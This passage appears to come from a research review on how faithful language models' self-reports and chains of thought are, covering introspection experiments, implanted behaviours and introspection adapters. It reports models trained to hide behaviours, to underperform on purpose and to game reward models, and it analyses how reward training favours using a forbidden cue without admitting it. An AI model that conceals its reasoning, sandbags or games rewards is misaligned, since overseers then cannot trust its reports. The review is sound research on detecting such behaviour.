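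Much of a model's computation also happens between one token and the next and never appears in the text. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, alongside other parts that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. People can't report how they retrieve 4 × 6 either, but they can say that they just knew the answer.

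Even a chain of thought that comes before the answer can be a justification for an answer already chosen. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote its derivation as if it had reasoned forward to 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

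Models also tend to write connected prose, while people thinking aloud produce fragments that a listener can hardly follow. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared real students' think-aloud remarks with ones that models wrote for simulated students, and found the models' versions too coherent, wordy and confident. This was an imitation task, so it does not measure how models reason for themselves. It does suggest that they tend to write text a reader can follow even when the task calls for something rougher, and protocol analysis counts such tidying as explaining rather than thinking aloud.

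A chain of thought is therefore best treated as a partial record. The model may use the intermediate results to reach its answer, especially on hard problems, but we need separate evidence that the sentences connecting and justifying those results are faithful.

### Some questions demand more than others

The example of the professor's opinion shows how much the demands of a question can vary. These four are in order of difficulty:

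1. **"Did the prompt include anyone's opinion?"** The model only has to read the text, and anyone can check the answer.
2. **"Would you still have chosen Hohokam without that sentence?"** The model has to predict its own behaviour after one particular edit. Rerunning the edited prompt checks the prediction.
3. **"What is the smallest change that would have made you choose Mississippian?"** The model has to compare many possible edits. One rerun shows whether its suggestion works, but it takes many to show that nothing smaller would.
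4. **"Why did you choose Hohokam?"** The model has to pick out the causes and describe how they led to the answer. Reruns can test the causes it names but not the internal steps it describes.

Hypothetical questions are a poor choice with people, who have to predict what they would do rather than remember what they did. A model asked about the effect of a specific edit also has to predict, but a developer can rerun it with that edit to get the right answer and use that answer for training.

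"Why" and "how" questions leave the most room for invention. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote that it had jotted down words, pictured the animals on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It could not have read anything aloud, and this version did not write hidden drafts. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating the way people describe writing. The request made such imitation easy because it assumed that the model had gone through a humanlike creative process. If they had asked about the rhyme scheme instead, the answer would have been in the poem itself.

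Comșa and Shanahan's other case is harder to classify. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, and it is not in the model's input. At a low temperature, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the report through the sentence.

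In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this is like reading your own temperature off a thermometer, which anyone else could do just as well. They asked four newer models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

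The objection is a good reason not to treat such reports as evidence of special self-knowledge, but it does not show that the relevant information was missing. A model may hold useful information and still answer from the most obvious clue. G. and Lindsey found that one model internally represented how unlikely each new token had been according to its own predictions. Since a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, this signal could in principle support a better estimate of temperature than the style of the sentence does. The models that Song and colleagues tested showed no sign of using such a signal.

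The wording of the question affects which of these happens. In another experiment, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. When the prompt explained the procedure, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the concept. The explanation seems to have helped the model identify the injected concept. Psychologists worry that background information helps people make up answers, but this prompt produced almost no false reports in trials without an injection.

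It also helps to ask separately whether something happened and what it was. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models decide whether something was injected before they identify it, and that they tend to fall back on guesses such as "apple". A developer who requires a name for every detection will therefore collect correct detections with invented contents, and can avoid this by accepting answers such as "yes, but I cannot tell what".

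### How well models explain themselves without special training

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two details and guesses the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

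The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and five different models served as predictors. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

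For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This was a gain of 10.3 of the 28.8 percentage points available, for a score of about 36%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. The smallest model scored lowest, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Some explanations also did harm. In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women switched places. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average score, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Some smaller models' explanations made predictions about the dilemmas less accurate.

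Two further results weaken the scores as evidence of self-knowledge. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change, and reading an explanation reduced this error by a third to a half. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting this tendency. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models' own explanations were better, but another model's explanations provided most of the same predictive value.

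The researchers also tested whether the Qwen 3 models' behaviour was easier to predict from their explanations to users or from their raw chains of thought. The explanations were more useful, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. Protocol analysis would suggest the opposite, because the chains of thought were produced during the work. One possible reason for the result is that the model was asked to pick out what mattered when it wrote an explanation, while a predictor may miss the relevant points in a long text. The comparison measured usefulness for prediction, so the chains of thought could still contain more of the steps that led to the answers.

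A stricter test found much less self-knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 how an input would have to differ for them to give the opposite answer. Each case had only two to four facts, and each model judged every possible combination. For example, a model saw all 1,920 combinations of age and education and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000. The researchers could therefore find the smallest edit that would change any given answer.

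When the models could suggest any change, their suggestions almost always changed their answers but were far too large. Every edit that OpenAI's o3 suggested changed its answer, but its edits for house prices overshot the smallest edit that would have worked by an average of 42% of the data's range. When asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases.

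When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models made edits that were too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks and models, only 15% of suggestions matched the smallest successful edit.

Unstable answers do not explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 compared the sizes of edits perfectly in a separate test. DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought suggest a better explanation. In 30 of them on house prices, the model carefully worked out which edits were smaller but never tried to predict its own answer after an edit. It wrote as if some other system were making the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only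 from 21% to 23%.

### Why the findings are compatible

The title of Barez and colleagues' paper, first released in 2025, seems to contradict the positive result, but their standard is much stricter. They require that the steps in a chain of thought make a difference to the answer, that the answer depends on the stated reasoning, that the text discloses every critical cause (though not every internal computation), and that the reasoning is sound. They argue that a single sequence of text is still likely to miss important causes, because a model runs many computations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes.

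Much of the evidence comes from older models and tests with planted hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The argument about parallel computation does not depend on them, but how much that argument matters for a given task has to be measured.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an account that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. Yet in many settings, replacing such a chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had affected the answer. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning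 did not mention it.

They then sampled repeatedly to see whether the models would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions, while the other two did so on fewer than 50%. For hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference. This shows that some models can mention a hint they usually leave out, but a user who sees only one response doesn't benefit from a mention in a later attempt.

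These findings are consistent with each other. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 135, and its answer would change if the pressure fell to 128. The explanation that his blood pressure is high would help an observer predict the model's answers for similar patients fairly well, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues found. The explanation that a pressure of 110 would have changed the answer is true but doesn't show how close the decision was, and the same explanation with 132 is false. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found both kinds of error. None of the three explanations describes the computation that turned 135 into a diagnosis, which is the concern of Barez and colleagues.

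The stricter test matters because people often rely on chains of thought as if they met that standard. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. Explanations that improve predictions on average do not justify that reliance, since a doctor needs to know whether the explanation for a particular patient is misleading.

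Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting their own behavior because ordinary training never rewards it. Pretraining rewards predicting other people's text, and later training rewards good answers. A developer who wants to reward self-prediction can start with questions about the effect of one specific edit, since rerunning the model with that edit shows whether the prediction was right. The developer can add open "why" questions later, turning each cause the model names into an edit and testing it the same way.

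## Checking that the information can be reported, using implanted behaviours

Before training a model to give better self-reports, a developer needs to know whether the model can put the relevant information into words at all. If it can't, rewarding correct reports will mostly reward good guesses. This is hard to check with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the true answers to most questions about it. Researchers get around the problem with implanted behaviours, which are preferences or habits that they train into a model on purpose. The method has four steps:

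1. Choose a behaviour that the model would not otherwise show and that nobody could guess.
2. Train the model on examples of the behaviour, leaving out any description of it.
3. Confirm on new cases that the model now behaves this way.
4. Ask the model about the behaviour in a separate context, and compare its answer with what it does.

The separate context matters because a model that can see its own choices could infer the answer from them, as any reader could.

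### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, applied this method to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Theirs is the set-up that Atkinson and colleagues later used for Gregor Samsa. Each of 100 characters makes one kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The five attribute weights are random numbers between −100 and 100, and a character prefers the option with the higher score

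U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where w₁ to w₅ are the weights and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, converted to a common scale.

Suppose that Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, and that two condos differ only in these respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo has 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for light, and the second has 0.2 and 0.4. The first scores −72 + 20 = −52 and the second −16 + 16 = 0, so Macbeth chooses the second, which is darker and has a lower ceiling. With random weights, a character is as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one.

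The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character. They had the models make 50 new choices per character and calculated which weights best explained them. These weights correlated 0.84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. The researchers then asked the models to consider a new pair of options and state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

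| Correlation between stated weights and the weights implied by the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
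| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control. The original models could guess only from ordinary tastes, so their guesses would have agreed somewhat with the choices if the choices still partly reflected those tastes, but there was almost no agreement.

The researchers trained the models to report by showing them the correct weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. Macbeth's weights contain no information about Thor's, so the improvement from about 0.5 to 0.75 must have come from information that the models had already picked up from Thor's choices but had not been expressing well. Only 50 examples were needed to bring this out. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found for people on such tasks at about 0.80.

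This training used the random weights as the correct answers, although the models had ended up with slightly different ones. The researchers did this deliberately because the differences probably reflected common-sense tastes, and they did not want the models to improve merely by learning to mention those. As a result, some of the training answers described the model slightly inaccurately.

The last two rows concern preferences that nobody had implanted. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on their own ideas of what each would like. Training on reports helped here too, so the models had learned more than to repeat implanted weights. But this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could again help a model report accurately. Different models may have similar ideas of Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, and the training may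 have taught them to express such ideas as numbers.

### Where a preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues examined the internals of models trained in the same way to learn why their 32-billion-parameter model chose well for Gregor Samsa and the other characters long before it could describe the characters' preferences.

The training left the model's original weights unchanged and stored everything the model learned in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to each layer. The researchers could therefore remove what the model had learned from more and more of the 64 layers, starting once from the bottom and once from the top, and measure how well the choices and descriptions still matched the hidden weights. The removals affected the later version of the model five or six layers earlier than the version that reported badly.

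This suggests that the preferences moved to earlier layers during training. Each layer can use only what earlier layers pass to it. A preference that enters the computation late can still affect the choice, but it may come too late for the parts of the network that put information into words.

To test this idea, Atkinson and colleagues controlled where a smaller model could store the preferences. When they trained all 40 layers, the model never learned to describe its choices accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and its descriptions were much better. When they trained only later layers, its descriptions were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them, so training fewer layers was not enough to improve the descriptions. This is the best evidence that location matters, because the researchers set the location themselves.

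The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative scores, so they tended to report the opposite of what they did. A model with no information about random weights should score about zero, so a clearly negative score means that some information reached the report, but with the wrong sign. Atkinson and colleagues have not confirmed an explanation, but they speculate that these models stored the preferences only in later layers, since the 40-layer model showed the same pattern when its later layers were trainable.

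The question format also mattered. In the main experiments, the models had to state the weights immediately. When the researchers let the largest model reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. They tried this on only one training run, but the result suggests that even early in training, the model could work out its preferences if allowed to reason before answering, perhaps by considering imaginary choices.

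### Detecting a shared cause

The researchers also looked for a way to recognize accurate reporters without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the same new character and the same data. One adapter in each pair was attached to the early version of the large model and reported badly, while the other was attached to the late version and reported well. For every component of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and to reporting.

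They then compared the two patterns of contributions, using a measure that equals 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

As a check, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect. In these models, choosing and reporting evidently shared more of their components.

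The scores of the two groups overlap too much to classify a single model. The adapters in each pair were also added to models with different amounts of earlier training, which might itself have affected the similarity. A comparison of 100 characters within one model avoids this problem, but similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated there (0.20). The delay between choosing well and reporting well may not occur in all models. In Gemma 4 models, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor, although one model in this family that reported accurately also stored its preferences early.

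### Is reachable information like heeded information?

These results resemble Ericsson and Simon's account of people, who can report what they paid attention to but not everything that guides their behaviour. A preference stored in late layers can control a model's choices even when the model can't report it, much as a well-practised skill can guide a person who can't describe it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of what a model represents can be reported. For each word, they found the internal pattern that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from these word patterns and a remainder. The part built from word patterns accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's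 variance.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping only the part built from word patterns put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with equal strength.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its word pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Both tasks depended on the language, but the swap changed only the model's reports.

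The comparison with people fails here because the question can determine whether the model's information takes a reportable form. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model read a passage that called for an adjective. When its task was to predict the next word, it produced an adjective, but the word pattern for "adjective" did not become active. When the model was asked beforehand for the part of speech, the pattern became active while it was reading. The model used the information in both cases.

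A question that comes first can change how the model processes everything after it, so asking first may produce better reports but risks changing the behaviour that the developer wants to learn about. Asking last leaves the stored results of the earlier text unchanged.

Heeded information belongs to one occasion, whereas Gregor Samsa's dislike of noise is a lasting feature of the trained model, closer to something a person knows. When the model described his preferences, it had no earlier choice to remember. No one has shown that storing preferences in early layers turns them into the word patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found. The useful part of the parallel for implanted preferences is that information can guide behaviour without reaching speech.

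### One adapter for many models

Reporting five numbers for an invented character is a very narrow kind of self-report. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe many kinds of behaviour in plain language. They made several hundred variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One played down fire safety risks, one mentioned tidal pools in any context, and one answered math questions correctly only when the user gave a password.

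They then trained a single introspection adapter by attaching it to each variant in turn. With the adapter attached, each variant had to describe its own behaviour when asked general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. Because the adapter and the questions were the same for all the variants, memorizing one answer would not work, and the adapter had to bring out something that differed between them.

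The first stage also taught the adapter to report behaviours that the variants didn't have, so the researchers added a second. They sampled reports from variants they had set aside and had another model score each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to give higher probability to reports that scored at least 7 than to reports that scored at least two points lower. They also trained it to give higher probability to true descriptions than to descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The second stage made the reports more accurate for both familiar and new kinds of behaviour.

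The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to disclose them. An AI investigator identified 59% of the behaviours with access to the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess was enough. Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

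Reports can also omit part of a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to refuse harmful requests in plain text but answer in code when the requests were in code. With the adapter and a further step that summarized many reports, seven of the nine models reported at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but none of the nine mentioned the code. The researchers point out that the names of the codes appeared only in users' messages during training, and the models had learned to write only the replies.

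Another model had 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, getting high scores from the reward models used in training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it. It never stated the goal, so a developer would not learn from its reports why it had the habits.

False reports are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter often makes it claim one anyway. In one test, 33.0% of responses from two models that had learned to underperform on purpose mentioned something like it, compared with 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not underperform. If one in ten models underperformed on purpose and these rates held, about four in five such reports would be false.

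The training examples also affect what the adapter reports. When the researchers included 100 variants with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, correct reports about misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect the harmless examples taught the adapter to expect harmless behaviour. If so, its reports combine information from the model with assumptions about what models are usually like.

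Yet the reports are not only guesses. In a smaller model, adding a single list of numbers to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The list was the same for every variant, so it could not contain their different descriptions, and it was too simple to compute them. The variants must already have held much of the information in a form close to words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an existing ability more than it teaches a new one.

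### Labels from disturbances inside the model

Implanted habits test whether a model can describe its dispositions, but not whether it can report what is happening inside it on one occasion. To train that second kind of report, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, changed the model's activations themselves, so they knew the correct answer. They gave the model ten numbered sentences, added the activation pattern for a concept to its activations over one of them, and trained it to give that sentence's number. The text is the same whichever sentence they choose, so the model can't work out the answer from the text alone.

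They avoided asking whether the model noticed a disturbance, because that question does not work for small models. In an 8-billion-parameter model, adding a pattern made "yes" a more likely answer to every question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The increases for the real question and for these control questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.999).

Training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. These figures are averages over many layers and strengths of disturbance, and the two larger models scored 100% at their best settings even before training.

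Hahami and colleagues also tested a task that was not part of the training, deciding which of two sentences had the stronger disturbance. The smallest model improved from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they describe as generalization. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the trained model was barely better than chance. But at its best settings it got every comparison right, so some of what it had learned carried over. Training with random noise instead of concept patterns raised the smallest model's accuracy at finding the disturbed sentence to only 14.9%.

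Finding the disturbed sentence may be an easy form of self-report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, saved during its first round of training, on a similar task with nine sentences. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find the disturbed sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

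A model can therefore carry information in an easily readable form long before it uses that information in an answer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the probe beat chance, with an accuracy of 37.2%. Much of the signal thus comes from how such networks pass information along, and learning to report it may require little more than connecting it to an answer. Rubin and colleagues warn against treating success on this task as evidence that a model can explain its reasoning.

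The same fully trained model found the sentence 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was in the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when it was in a slightly later layer. A poor result in one set-up therefore doesn't show that the model is generally unable to report such things.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found one reason why available information may not reach a model's answer. They asked three models which of ten positions had been disturbed, with "none" as an option. A small set of attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, influenced whether a model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, helped determine which position it named.

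When the researchers restored the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the models reported fewer positions, even when the router heads still carried the location. On a test of self-reports, such a model would appear to lack the information. Training might help it considerably by making it more likely to report, without giving it any new information about itself.

### Observing a process or recalling a description

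An accurate report about an implanted behaviour may still not come from the process that produces the behaviour. Training on Macbeth's choices could change how the model picks condos and, separately, store something like the statement that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. When asked about Macbeth, the model could then retrieve that statement without using any part of the process by which it chooses.

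In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out that this problem affects most experiments of this kind. Researchers change the model and find that its report changes to match, but the change may have affected the report without going through the behaviour. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, and who correctly says "I did that" without having noticed it.

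In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its answers to certain questions. The model could then predict those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had never been trained to make such predictions. But it may only have learned to associate each question with a word, and then produced that word both when answering the question and when predicting its answer.

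The objection matters because a stored description, like any ungrounded report, can go out of date when the model changes. Training also can't supply a description for every situation a model might encounter. Morris and Plunkett expect reports that depend on the process itself to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Atkinson and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. If choosing and reporting use the same components, the report probably does not come from an entirely separate description. The model might still store a single description of Gregor Samsa's tastes and use it for both tasks. The description would then be one cause of the choices, and changing it would change both the choices and the report. That is good enough for many practical purposes, even though the model would not be observing its own choices. The worrying case is a model that reports from a separate description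 that happens to be accurate. Atkinson and colleagues call this a "correct confabulator" and suggest that accurate reporters with low similarity scores may be examples.

To rule out a separate copy, researchers need a change that could produce the right report only through its effect on the model's internal state. Morris and Plunkett thought that Lindsey's injected concepts met this requirement. Adding the pattern for capital letters might make a model write about capital letters, but there seemed to be no reason for it to make the model say that someone had injected a thought.

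A reader then suggested that the model might answer "yes" because the added pattern makes it inclined to bring up the concept, and "yes" gives it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model would name a concept whether it answered yes or no, and the results were similar. This makes the reader's explanation less likely, though Morris and Plunkett now acknowledge that the experiment may not avoid the problem.

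Introspection Fine-Tuning is less vulnerable to the objection because the researchers pick a sentence at random each time, so the model could not have stored a description of the choice during training. Its weakness is that the signal is so easy to read. Rubin and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports of internal signals can rely on other information that is merely correlated with those signals. Deliberately changing the signals during training reduced this reliance.

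### When the information is out of reach

Supervised fine-tuning on correct reports raises the probability of the true description. Suppose that b is the true description and z is all the information about its own behaviour that the model can use while writing. The best the model can learn is to give each description the probability

P(b | z)

which is how likely the description is to be true given that information. If z says a lot about the behaviour, the report will follow the behaviour. If z says nothing about it, this becomes P(b), the share of training examples that had this description. The model will then confidently claim whatever behaviours were common in its training set, and more examples of the same kind will only make it better at imitating their frequencies.

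The introspection adapter's false reports look like a mixture of these two cases. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment avoids the same error because its weights are random, so the model can't infer Thor's weights from what is typical of other characters.

If a model can't report something, its developer can train it more on reports or let it reason before it reports. Reasoning first seems to have helped the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model. The developer can also train the behaviour for longer or only in early layers, but this is practical only while the behaviour is being implanted. Teaching the model the right answer directly would also make the report correct, but it would create a separate description that can go out of date.

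Testing a model on behaviours outside the training set helps show which kind of learning has taken place. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter for a 14-billion-parameter model and increased the number of training categories from one to seven. The rate of correct reports on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. A developer who tested only familiar kinds of behaviour would greatly overestimate what the model could report.

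Behaviours that a model already has are harder still to report. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours that models never reported without an adapter. The adapter reported them correctly 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviours were added after it was trained, but 8% and 10% of the time when they had been in the model from the start. Most of what developers want to know about a model concerns behaviours it already has, so success with implanted behaviours is better treated as an upper estimate.

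## Why rewarding explanations for how they read teaches confabulation

Training can make a model's reports less accurate even when the model has the information it needs. Developers often reward whole responses, explanations included, for how good they look to a person or to a reward model that imitates people's preferences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that such training may work against faithful explanations, because a coherent explanation is enough to satisfy the judge. The argument has four steps:

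1. The judge reads the prompt and the response but has no record of the computation that connects them.
2. The judge gives some accounts of an answer higher scores than others.
3. The true account is sometimes one of those with a lower score.
4. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, so in these cases it favours a false account.

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the response y, not on what caused the answer. A response that chooses Hohokam and discusses temple mounds gets the same score whether the temple mounds or the professor's opinion led the model to that answer. If it outscores a response that mentions the professor, it does so even when the professor's opinion was the real cause. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that a reward model can't distinguish real reasoning from a later rationalization from the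 text alone.

Nobody has to intend this outcome, and the reward is the same whether the model confabulates or conceals what it knows.

### A worked case

Suppose a prompt contains a cue that the developer has told the model not to use. The model answers 90% of questions correctly with the cue and 60% without it. The judge gives 0 points for a wrong answer and 1 point for a correct one, reduced to 0.4 if the model's explanation mentions using the cue.

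| What the model does | Chance of a correct answer | Score if correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue and doesn't mention it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Solves the problem unaided | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Uses the cue and admits it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Marking down admitted violations is a reasonable way to discourage violations, but it penalises only those the model admits. Training will therefore favour using the cue without admitting it.

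Changing the score for admissions doesn't solve the problem. Call this score s, so that using the cue and admitting it earns 0.9s. Once s is above 2/3, this earns more than solving the problem unaided, but it still earns less than silence until s reaches 1. If s is above 1, admitting pays better than silence, but it also pays better for a model that never used the cue. The gain from an admission is

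0.9(s − 1) if the model used the cue, and 0.6(s − 1) if it did not.

These two amounts are both positive, both negative or both zero, so no value of s rewards admissions only when they are true. Depending on s, the model learns either never to mention the cue or to credit it every time.

Now suppose the judge detects a share d of the cases where the model silently uses the cue, and scores them 0.4, as if the model had admitted it. Silent use then earns 0.9 − 0.54d on average, which is less than the 0.6 for unaided work once d is above about 56%. Above that level, training discourages using the cue, but it still doesn't encourage admitting it, because silent use earns more than the 0.36 for admitted use unless the judge catches every case.

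Admitting use earns a model more reward than concealing it only if the judge penalizes concealed use that it detects more than admitted use. If the judge gives no reward for such use, admitting earns more on average once the judge detects over 60% of concealed use. Some developers avoid the conflict by rewarding admissions separately from the answer.

### Do judges mark admissions down?

Chua and Evans looked for evidence that real judges score true accounts lower. They collected pairs of responses to the same question. Both responses gave the answer that a cue had suggested, but only one described the cue's influence. They had no access to developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that didn't describe the cue's influence scored higher 63% of the time for Gemini's reasoning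 model and 71% for Qwen's.

Some of the prompts warned the model not to let the cue bias it, which would justify a lower score for admitting that the cue had influenced the answer. But GPT-4o also preferred responses that didn't mention the professor's opinion, a cue that came with no such warning. Chua and Evans suggest that a judge may mistake a true admission for a made-up one because the judge doesn't know that the answer changed. Readers may also prefer a simple argument to one that backtracks.

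A preference for short responses has a similar effect. When the shorter response was always the winner, the silent one won 69 to 82% of the time, depending on the model. This experiment shows what a plausible judge rewards, but GPT-4o was only a stand-in, so it is indirect evidence about how existing models came to write as they do.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews research showing that penalizing unwanted content in a model's written reasoning can remove the content without stopping the behaviour.

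### An answer book that the model must not use

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the whole argument in two settings that resemble the worked case. In the first, called Math Book, a model solves multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. It also contains the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

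In the second setting, BiasQA, the model fills in a blank with a male or female pronoun. In one example, a client calls a toolmaker "after hearing a good review of ___ service and products". The prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions, so the profession is the forbidden cue.

The researchers measured how much the model relied on the cues by running it again without them. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They used a larger model to label each explanation as admitting or not admitting use of the cue. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 95% of a sample for Math Book but only 79% for BiasQA, so the BiasQA admission rates are less reliable.

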